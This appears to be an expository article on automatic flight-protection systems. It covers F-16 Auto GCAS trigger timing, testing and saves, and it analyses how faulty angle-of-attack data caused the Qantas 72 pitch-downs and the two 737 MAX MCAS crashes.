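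The prediction is necessary because no single altitude is right for every dive. If an aircraft flies at constant speed *v* and pulls *n* times gravity, the height it loses while pulling out of a dive at angle γ is

(v²/g) · ln((n − cos γ) / (n − 1))

For a jet at 250 m/s (about 490 knots) and a 5 g pull, leaving out the time needed to roll, the formula gives:

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost for each second of delay |
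|---|---|---|
| 10° | 24 m | 43 m |
| 30° | 210 m | 125 m |
| 60° | 750 m | 217 m |
| 90° | 1,420 m | 250 m |

A system that always pulled up at 750 m would act at the right moment in a 60° dive. It would interrupt the pilot nearly 17 seconds too early in a 10° dive, and in a vertical dive it would act too late to prevent a crash. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-22 programme nevertheless chose a preset altitude and dropped the terrain scan, but kept the recovery manoeuvre.

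When the danger has passed, the system returns control to the pilot. In Griffin and colleagues' design, the recovery request includes a "termination angle", apparently the climb angle at which the pull-up should stop. The published accounts describe no test of whether the pilot is conscious. If the pilot were still unconscious and the jet dived again, the monitor would have to trigger again.

### Do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions

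The designers ranked three requirements. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the Air Force's *Airman* magazine, gives their definitions:

- *Do no harm.* The system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
- *Do not interfere.* Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation without activating it.
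- *Prevent collisions.* The system must steer the aircraft away from the ground.

When two requirements conflict, the system follows the higher-priority one, so it allows some crashes by design. According to Griffin and colleagues, it becomes inactive if preventing a collision might harm the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission.

The ranking also determines what happens when a component fails. The F-16's flight-control computer has redundant channels, but the equipment that holds the map and makes the predictions may not. Griffin and colleagues put monitors in the flight-control computer to check that equipment, and the computer carries out a recovery only if the monitors classify it as safe. SOTER's monitor instead switches to the backup whenever it cannot rule out danger.

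The difference makes sense because an F-16 pilot rarely needs saving. If faults kept the system inactive for 1% of flying time, it would miss about one save in 100. If it acted on faulty data instead, each fault could cause a needless 5 g pull-up, perhaps with another jet just above. The same ranking could be a poor choice for a learned policy that often heads for the ground.

### How late pilots pull up

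The developers ran a flight-test programme with Sweden in 1997 to define what counted as a nuisance. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes the tests. Pilots flew towards terrain under various conditions and pulled up by hand when they reached their comfort threshold. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, so the team could tell whether the pilots had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to.

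The team measured each pull-up by its *available reaction time*, rather than by height as earlier researchers had. This is how much longer the pilot could have waited before the aircraft's best recovery would only just clear the ground. Pilots regard an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it begins with more than 1.5 seconds still available. That single limit was a good approximation, and it should apply to other aircraft too, because the recovery already accounts for how well each one can manoeuvre. Pilots also want the recovery to be aggressive, since a gentle pull-up would have to start sooner.

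The 1.5 seconds became the system's error budget, so the safety margins the software adds for errors in the map, the navigation and the predicted recovery must not together make it trigger more than 1.5 seconds early. Shallow dives leave the least room for error. On the figures in the table, a 20 m map error uses almost half a second of the budget in a 10° dive but less than a tenth of a second in a 60° dive.

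Burns said the finished system acts with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left. A pilot who intends to pull up has therefore usually done so at least 0.7 seconds before the system would act. In a car at 100 km/h, there is no such gap between when a driver would brake and when automatic braking must start.

The limit comes from planned test dives. A pilot concentrating on a target may pull up later than in a test, and the interval between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds allows for some of that delay.

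### What the pilot can still do

As a recovery approaches, the pilot hears a warning and sees two chevrons move together on the head-up display. The system takes over whether or not the pilot reacts, and it can cancel the pilot's stick inputs if necessary. However, a pilot who pulls harder than 5 g adds to the recovery. In the first save, in November 2014, the pilot was diving steeply to fire at a ground target. He pulled 7 g and, according to one passage in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recovered 1,680 feet (510 m) above the ground, about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have managed alone. Another passage in the same article gives the recovery height as just over 500 feet.

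The pilot can also override the system or switch it off. A separate function lets a disoriented pilot request a recovery before the last moment. The X-62A's safety trips, by contrast, return control from the automation to the pilot.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that their trust depended mainly on whether the system avoided false alarms. The paper also warns that pilots who expect the system to step in might fly more aggressively and use its chevrons to judge how close to the ground they can get.

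### The flight tests

Development began in 1984 on a research F-16. By 2009, Skoog counted more than 2,500 automatic recoveries on that aircraft, with over 40 evaluation pilots. He adds that the system prevented the loss of the aircraft in 1995. A version for the whole range of F-16 flight was ready in 1998, but it needed new hardware that was too expensive until other upgrades supplied it. A 2003 order from the Secretary of Defense to halve accidents revived the project.

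The final test programme used an F-16D. Skoog's plan covered speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum, dives of up to 90°, upright and inverted flight, and different loads and terrain. The team would simulate every run first. On smooth terrain, the first flights would start the recovery with at least 4 seconds of available reaction time, and later flights would reduce this to 3, 2 and then 1.5 seconds. The team would stop reducing it earlier if the crew became uncomfortable. People in a ground control room watched altitude, speed and dive angle and could call an abort.

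The service version triggers with less than a second left. If the team kept to the 1.5-second minimum in flight, it tested shorter margins only in simulation.

Shapiro writes that by the end of the programme in 2010, the team had flown 103 flights with 1,670 automatic *fly-ups* (recoveries) and no failures. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* gives more than 141 flight hours, or about one fly-up every five minutes. If the fly-ups were a random sample, the failure rate would be below about one in 560, at 95% confidence. But the team chose the test conditions, so this figure is weak evidence of the failure rate in conditions they did not think of.

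These runs show that the system recovers the aircraft when a pilot deliberately flies at the ground. To test for unwanted fly-ups, the pilot has to fly low without trying to trigger the system. The last flight tested this, and a Lockheed engineer who had worked on the design since 1989 reported no nuisance activations, even when the jet was low enough to raise dust from the desert floor.

### Counting saves

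The fourth save, in May 2016, is the best documented. An allied student pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His jet fell from over 3 miles to under 4,400 feet (1,340 m) in seconds while his instructor radioed him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and began to climb, and the student regained consciousness during the recovery. The instructor could not tell whether the student or Auto GCAS had flown the pull-up until they watched the display recording after landing.

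The Air Force confirms each save after a review that can take up to three months, so there are two totals for 2020, one from the Air Force Safety Center, which Asia Times reported, and a slightly later one from AFRL. Aerospace Testing International reported an earlier count. The latest figure found on an Air Force page is in AFRL's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The manufacturer repeated its own higher count in December 2026, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*.

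| Count up to | Aircraft saved | Pilots saved | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 4 | 4 | Shapiro |
| July 2019 | – | 8 | Aerospace Testing International |
| January 2020 | 9 | 10 | Asia Times |
| July 2020 | 10 | 11 | AFRL |
| Undated | 11 | 12 | AFRL |
| December 2026 | 12 | at least 13 | JNS |

There are more pilots than aircraft because one jet had two people on board. Air Force Materiel Command counted 87 F-16s and 69 lives lost to ground collisions between 1979 and about 2010, or about 0.8 deaths per aircraft. At that rate, the 12 crashes would have killed nine or ten of the 13 people on board.

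There is no official figure for saves per flying hour, but a rough estimate is possible. By 2016 the system was on more than 600 F-16s, and Griffin and colleagues assumed 300 hours a year per aircraft when they calculated the benefits for older F-16s. That gives about 180,000 hours a year and, because the Air Force equipped the fleet gradually, at most about a million in total by July 2020. By this estimate, the system saved about one aircraft per 100,000 flying hours.

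The rate of saves appears to have fallen since then. The Air Force confirmed ten in the first six years, and the total has grown by only two in the six years since. If the rate had stayed constant, the chance of a split at least this skewed towards the early years would be only about 1.5%. Pilots may be having fewer emergencies, the fleet may be flying less, or the published count may be out of date.

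The Safety Center reported no F-35 saves by mid-2020, when 92% of the Air Force's F-35As had software that could run the system. The F-35 programme office expects the system to prevent more than 26 collisions over the life of the fleet.

The designers expected the system to prevent 98% of the kinds of ground collision that had happened before. Twelve saves are too few to confirm that, because even if no F-16 with the system had hit the ground, the true figure could be as low as 78%, at 95% confidence.

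### False activations and fixes

No count of false activations in service appears to be public, so outsiders cannot compare needless fly-ups with saves. A system that triggered one needless fly-up every 10,000 flying hours would trigger about ten for every aircraft it saved. Whether pilots would accept that depends on what they were doing when the fly-ups happened.

*Fruits of Labor* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2016) reported that the 416th Flight Test Squadron was still testing fixes to problems found in the field, but gave no details. In April 2026, the Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the F-16 system, according to *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (Teichmann, 2026).

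### Crashes in jets without the system

Officers and pilots have said the system could have prevented fatal crashes of jets that did not have it. In 2001, a crash killed a test pilot from the 416th squadron and a photographer. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the squadron's commander later said that a fly-up could have saved them. Skoog counted seven preventable accidents that killed five people between the start of the final project and 2009.

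Two more F-16 pilots died in November and December 2014, just as the Air Force began installing the software. One of them became disoriented while approaching a base to land. The system might not have saved him, because Griffin and colleagues claim only that it would have prevented the past crashes in which the landing gear was up.

Older F-16s had to wait much longer. Their flight-control computers are analogue, with no software to change. In 2012 there were about 1,400 of these aircraft, 1,000 of them in foreign air forces. Griffin and colleagues' solution was to put a digital processor card in the spare slot of each of the computer's four redundant branches. The cards add the recovery commands to the pilot's stick and pedal signals before these reach the analogue circuits that keep the aircraft stable, so those circuits don't have to be modified or requalified.

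Taiwan ordered such a conversion in 2020. In December 2025, one of its pilots lost consciousness, and his jet fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before his wingman's radio calls woke him. The following month, another pilot crashed into the sea in an F-16V that still lacked Auto GCAS. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that the defence minister promised to start installing it at the end of 2026, if tests went well, and to finish by the end of 2027. A former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the crash on the missing system. Auto GCAS takes its data from the jet's mission computer, so it would not have worked if that computer had failed.

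### Why one late manoeuvre is enough

The monitor can wait so long because the situation is easy to predict. The ground doesn't move, the jet carries a map of it, and engineers know precisely how an F-16 responds. Climbing always takes the jet away from the ground, and it has enough speed to climb over almost anything. By slowing from 250 to 100 m/s, it can gain about 2,700 m of height, ignoring engine thrust and drag.

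A transport aircraft gains only about 600 m of altitude by slowing from 130 to 70 m/s, so it may be unable to climb over a mountain ahead. Burns said that a heavily loaded C-130 might need to turn away instead. Trombetta (2016, *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests*) and Gahan (2019, *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft*) flight-tested systems with several escape paths for such aircraft. With several paths, a monitor can wait to take over until only one still clears the ground, much as the parcel robot's monitor waited until only one of its two backups could recover.

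### Avoiding another jet

Mid-air collisions cause about 24% of F-16 losses, and AFRL built a second system, Auto ACAS, to prevent them during training. Another aircraft's path is much harder to predict than the ground. A jet that starts to pull 8 g moves about 40 m off its straight path in one second and about 160 m in two. A monitor that guarded against every possible turn would interrupt most dogfights.

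Auto ACAS gets around this with a data link, over which the jets continually exchange the avoidance manoeuvres they could make. They jointly select a combination so that they don't both turn the same way. The system chooses among nine manoeuvres: pushing the nose down, holding the current path with the controls locked, and seven ways of rolling and pulling. Like Auto GCAS, it acts at the last moment.

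The two systems can also conflict. Pulling up to avoid the ground could put a jet in another's path, and diving to avoid another jet could make it hit the ground. AFRL combined them in a third system, Auto ICAS, which ranks the competing commands, and completed a successful flight-test programme in 2017.

The data link delayed Auto ICAS. The tests used the pods that F-16s carry to record training flights, which worked for development but not for fleet use. AFRL said it was ready to hand over Auto ICAS but had no operational link that was fast enough and encrypted. It planned F-35 tests with the United Kingdom for summer 2022 and expected the same problem there. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an AFRL summary from September 2024, described the combined system as developed but gave no date for its entry into service.

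## Airliner protections that pushed the nose down

The designers of Auto GCAS preferred missing an occasional save to risking a recovery based on bad data. Two safety layers on airliners acted on bad data in three accidents, pushing the nose down when the aircraft was not close to a stall. On Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, this injured at least 119 people in 2008. On Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in 2019, both Boeing 737 MAX 8s, it led to crashes that killed 346 people.

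Both layers responded to the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the air meets the wing. Lift grows with this angle up to a point, beyond which the wing *stalls* and quickly loses lift. Lowering the nose is therefore the right response to a high angle. Small vanes on the fuselage measure the angle, but most airliners do not show it to the pilots.

### Two pitch-downs in clear air

On the A330, computers read the pilots' sidesticks and move the control surfaces, most of which have no mechanical link to the sidesticks. In their normal mode, the computers also provide envelope protection, which on this aircraft limits angle of attack, load, pitch, roll and speed.

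After a three-year investigation, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the Qantas accident to unit 1, one of the three units that supply the computers with air and motion data (*In-flight upset*, 2011). The unit probably labelled the value of one measurement as another from time to time. The computers then received brief spikes that the unit had marked as valid.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
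|---|---|
| 04:40:26 | Unit 1 begins sending wrong data at 37,000 feet |
| 04:40:28 | The autopilot disconnects and the captain takes over |
| 04:40:34 | First recorded angle-of-attack spike, 50.6° |
| 04:42:27 | First pitch-down |
| 04:45:08 | Second pitch-down |
| 04:45:11 | The computers drop to a mode with fewer protections |
| 05:32:08 | The aircraft lands at Learmonth, Western Australia |

The true angle of attack was about 2°. In the first pitch-down, the elevators moved 10° nose-down, out of a possible 15°, and the nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon. The captain pulled back on his sidestick almost at once, but this had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The vertical load went from 1 g to −0.8 g, which threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 60 passengers were sitting with their belts unfastened. Twelve people were seriously injured, and another 39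 needed hospital treatment.

The captain had already noticed that his display was unreliable and was flying by the standby instruments and the first officer's display. No warning on his screen indicated a problem with the protection, so he had no reason to expect the pitch-down and no obvious way to prevent another.

### How the spikes passed the checks

For most measurements, the A330's computers took the middle value of the three units, so a single wild value could not affect the result. They treated angle of attack differently because vane 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while vanes 2 and 3 are close together on the right. In a sideslip, both right-hand vanes can be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one. According to the ATSB, the computers used this procedure instead:

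1. They normally used the average of vanes 1 and 2 and limited how fast that average could change.
2. If either vane differed too much from the middle value of the three, they kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected that vane's data unit for the rest of the flight.
4. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they took one new average of vanes 1 and 2, without comparing it with vane 3 and without limiting the change.

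A single short spike did no harm because the reading was normal again by step 4, and a lasting fault did no harm because step 3 removed the unit. But if one spike ended within a second and another was present 1.2 seconds after the first began, step 4 let the second one through. The average of 50.6° and 2.3° is about 26°, far above any normal angle for an A330.

The limit on the rate of change was meant to keep out sudden jumps, but once a jump had got through, the limit slowed the return to the true value. Airbus's simulations reproduced the recorded movement with a false value of 26° that lasted about 0.4 seconds and then declined slowly. In response to the false value, the stall protection moved the elevators by 4°, and a function that compensates for the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed added another 6°.

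Averaging also kept the false reading from turning off the stall protection. The computers turned the protection off if the value they used fell outside −10° to +30°. The raw reading of 50.6° was outside that range, but its average with a true reading was inside it.

Once unit 1 had failed, the accident was not especially unlikely. In the 12 minutes after the first spike, about 4% of the flight recorder's once-a-second samples were 50.6°. If the spikes came at random, each 1.2-second period had roughly a 1 in 25 chance of ending on a spike.

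The A330's spare computers did not prevent a second pitch-down. After the first, the computer controlling the elevators detected that its two internal channels disagreed, and another computer took over. But all three main computers received the same data from unit 1 and processed it in the same way, and one of the others commanded the second pitch-down.

### A repair that created the gap

Airbus introduced the 1.2-second rule to fix an earlier problem. It had first given the A330 and A340 the procedure from the smaller A320. On an A340 test flight in December 1991, both right-hand vanes temporarily gave wrong readings, and the computers rejected the left-hand vane, which was correct. Airbus then redesigned the procedure, using 1.2 seconds as the longest it thought the aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring. The redesign went through safety assessment, simulation and testing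 again, but none of these revealed the new gap.

Airbus's safety assessment had listed almost exactly this danger, a pitch-down command "that cannot be counteracted by the crew". Its engineers found only one possible cause, two data units being wrong at once, and calculated that this would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The actual failure needed only one faulty unit. It happened once in 28 million flight hours, about 36 times the rate Airbus had aimed for, although one event gives only a loose estimate. That rate was still within the limit regulators set for a failure that can seriously injure a few people but not destroy the aircraft.

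Airbus first gave crews a procedure for turning off the suspect unit, which it had revised twice by January 2009. It then changed the software. According to the ATSB, the new version has no 1.2-second memory and checks whether each vane's reading is oscillating. If a reading is oscillating, the computers reject the unit supplying it for the rest of the flight. Qantas's A330s had the first version of the new software by November 2009.

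### MCAS on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has a mechanical control column, and its pilots could fly it without envelope protection. Boeing added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose at high angles of attack so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s. Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX* notes that Boeing wanted pilots of the previous model to be able to fly the MAX without further training.

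The original MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack vanes and did not compare its reading with the other's, so a single broken vane could trigger it.

MCAS moved the *horizontal stabiliser*, the large movable surface at the tail. Pilots normally adjust it, or *trim* the aircraft, in small steps with switches on the control column. The column itself moves the elevators, which are smaller and sit behind the stabiliser. On the Qantas flight, the protection moved only the elevators, so the aircraft responded normally as soon as the false value had faded. A stabiliser stays where the last command left it, so when an MCAS command ended, the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down until somebody trimmed it back.

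Published figures show that each MCAS command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5°, but nothing limited the total movement over repeated commands. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the software reset when the pilot released the trim switch, even after a brief touch. If the vane still gave a high reading five seconds later, MCAS commanded nose-down again.

If each activation moves the stabiliser by *a* and the pilot then trims it back by *b*, the leftover movement after *n* rounds is

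n · (a − b)

With *a* at 2.5° and *b* at 2°, each round leaves the stabiliser half a degree further nose-down. After five rounds the total is 2.5°, the same as one uncorrected command. To prevent this build-up, the pilot has to cancel every command completely for as long as the vane's reading is wrong. The cycle is far slower than the chattering of the quadrotor filters, but each round can leave the aircraft further out of trim.

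### Lion Air Flight 610

On 29 October 2018, the aircraft took off from Jakarta with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor that mechanics had recently installed. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by the Indonesian investigators KNKT, says the previous flight had similar problems. Its crew made an incomplete entry in the defect log, and nobody repaired the fault. The pilots did not know MCAS existed.

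With the flaps retracted, MCAS began trimming the nose down. The captain trimmed it back up, MCAS trimmed it down again, and this repeated for several minutes. MCAS commanded nose-down trim more than 20 times, according to published accounts of the recorder data. Near the end, the captain handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the uncorrected nose-down trim built up. The aircraft hit the sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to the ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*.

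Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that the investigators listed nine contributing factors rather than blaming MCAS alone. Euronews (2019) groups the causes into design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. Better maintenance would have removed the bad sensor, and better training might have led the crew to switch off the electric trim. But a design that lets one bad sensor trigger repeated nose-down commands relies on good maintenance and good training on every flight.

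### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

By the time of the second crash, on 10 March 2019, airlines had instructions for this failure, and the crew of Flight 302 followed part of them. They trimmed up and pulled on their control columns but did not cancel all of the nose-down movement. After two MCAS activations, they switched off electric trim, according to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*. They did this at 05:40:37 UTC, according to the cockpit recording quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*.

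The switches stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' electric trim, so they had to turn a wheel by hand to trim the aircraft. About half a minute later, both pilots strained to move the wheel and said that it was not working. When an aircraft flies fast with its stabiliser badly out of position, large air loads on the tail make the wheel very hard to turn.

The recorder data indicate that electric trim was working again about two and a half minutes after the cutout. The crew briefly trimmed the nose up, and about five seconds later MCAS commanded nose-down trim again. The aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

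Ethiopia's EAIB concluded in its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) that the repeated commands had put the aircraft in an "unrecoverable" dive. American and French investigators objected to the report, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The NTSB found that something, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off, and pointed out that Boeing had sent operators information on MCAS four months before the crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the NTSB also said the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. The French agency, the BEA (2023), agreed with the findings on MCAS but wanted more analysis of how the crew handled the minutes before MCAS first activated.

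A crew that trimmed the stabiliser back fully before using the cutout switches would probably have kept control. But the pilots had to work this out within a few minutes of take-off, with false warnings sounding, and they had received written instructions rather than formal training.

### The redesign

The FAA grounded the MAX and required four design changes before it could fly again, among them new flight-control software and an alert that tells pilots when the two vanes disagree, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*. The new software changes MCAS in three ways:

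- **Trigger.** MCAS compares both vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5°, it does not act, and Sassofia (2020), an aviation training company, adds that it stays off for the rest of the flight.
- **Repetition.** MCAS can act once for each period of high angle of attack. It can act again only after the measured angle has fallen below the trigger threshold. The pilots' use of the trim switches no longer resets it.
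- **Authority.** Boeing says that the total movement now has a limit that the pilots can always overcome with the control column.

Comparing two sensors can reveal that one is wrong but not which one, so a system with two can only switch itself off when they disagree. Suppose each vane reads falsely high on one flight in a million. The original MCAS would act wrongly on one flight in a million. The new one would do so only if both vanes read falsely high on the same flight, which is a one-in-a-trillion chance if the failures are independent, but it would be unavailable on about two flights in a million. That is a good trade-off because, as Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* points out, pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. The calculation fails if something such as ice affects both vanes in the same way, and the remaining protection is then the limits on MCAS's repetition and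 authority.

### The rules that apply after the trigger

In all three accidents, the layer worked as its designers had specified, lowering the nose because the measured angle of attack was too high. The pilots had better information but could not get the aircraft to act on it, for about two seconds over the Indian Ocean and for several minutes over the Java Sea. Better sensors and stricter checks would have made these events rarer, but Airbus had three sensors and a careful check, and a false value still got through. The rest of the design determines what happens when one does.

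Designers of a protection layer must choose what allows it to act again. The original MCAS reset when the pilot released the trim switch, so a pilot who trimmed against it triggered the next push. The redesigned version resets only after the angle of attack returns to normal. In the terms used for robots and drones, Boeing replaced a return condition that depended on the primary controller's actions with one that depends on the state of the machine. Because the angle must fall first, a vane stuck at a high reading can trigger MCAS only once.

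The limit on authority has to cover the total effect, because capping each intervention doesn't help if the interventions can add up. The control surface a command moves also matters, because a false stabiliser command remains after the false data ends, while a false elevator command does not. Airbus had also limited its protection in other ways. Below 500 feet, the stall protection needed two seconds of high readings before it acted, and the extra 6° was available only at high speed with the flaps and landing gear up. In simulations of a false pitch-down just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the crew did nothing.

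Who may override the layer depends on what else the override disables. An F-16 pilot can override Auto GCAS without giving up any other control, but the Ethiopian crew could stop MCAS only by giving up the electric trim they needed to undo its effects. An override that disables part of the primary controller's equipment may come too late to help, even if it stops the layer.

Letting the primary controller override the protection layer is reasonable when that controller is a trained pilot, whose repeated opposition is good evidence that the layer is wrong. It is much riskier with a learned policy, because a policy that keeps steering at a wall also opposes its monitor repeatedly. Engineers could instead treat a long run of interventions as a sign that either the policy or the monitor is at fault, and hand control to a safe default or a person.

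### What the protections prevent

Three accidents are poor evidence about the overall value of envelope protection. The A330 and A340 flew 28 million hours between 1992 and 2009 with only one known pitch-down of this kind. The manufacturer told the ATSB that the A320, A330 and A340 have lower accident rates than earlier generations of airliners. The ATSB found no sign that software-based flight controls had generally fallen short of suitable safety levels. But modern airliners also benefit from better navigation, ground-proximity warnings and training, so the lower accident rates don't show how much the protections contributed.

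People who defend the protections often cite the A320 that lost both engines to birds in January 2009 and landed on the Hudson River. The aircraft was slow late in its glide, and its stall protection was active while the captain pulled the nose up. It did not stall, though nobody can say whether it would have without the protection. All 155 people on board survived. The protection also limited how far the captain could raise the nose before touchdown, so it probably made the impact somewhat harder than a perfect flare would have.

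The crash of Air France Flight 447, an A330, in the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 shows the danger of losing this protection. Ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings disagreed, and the computers switched to the mode without stall protection. The crew then held the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Like the redesigned MCAS, the computers stopped intervening when their data became unreliable. Switching off MCAS does almost no harm, but on Flight 447 the crew turned out to need the protection that was removed.
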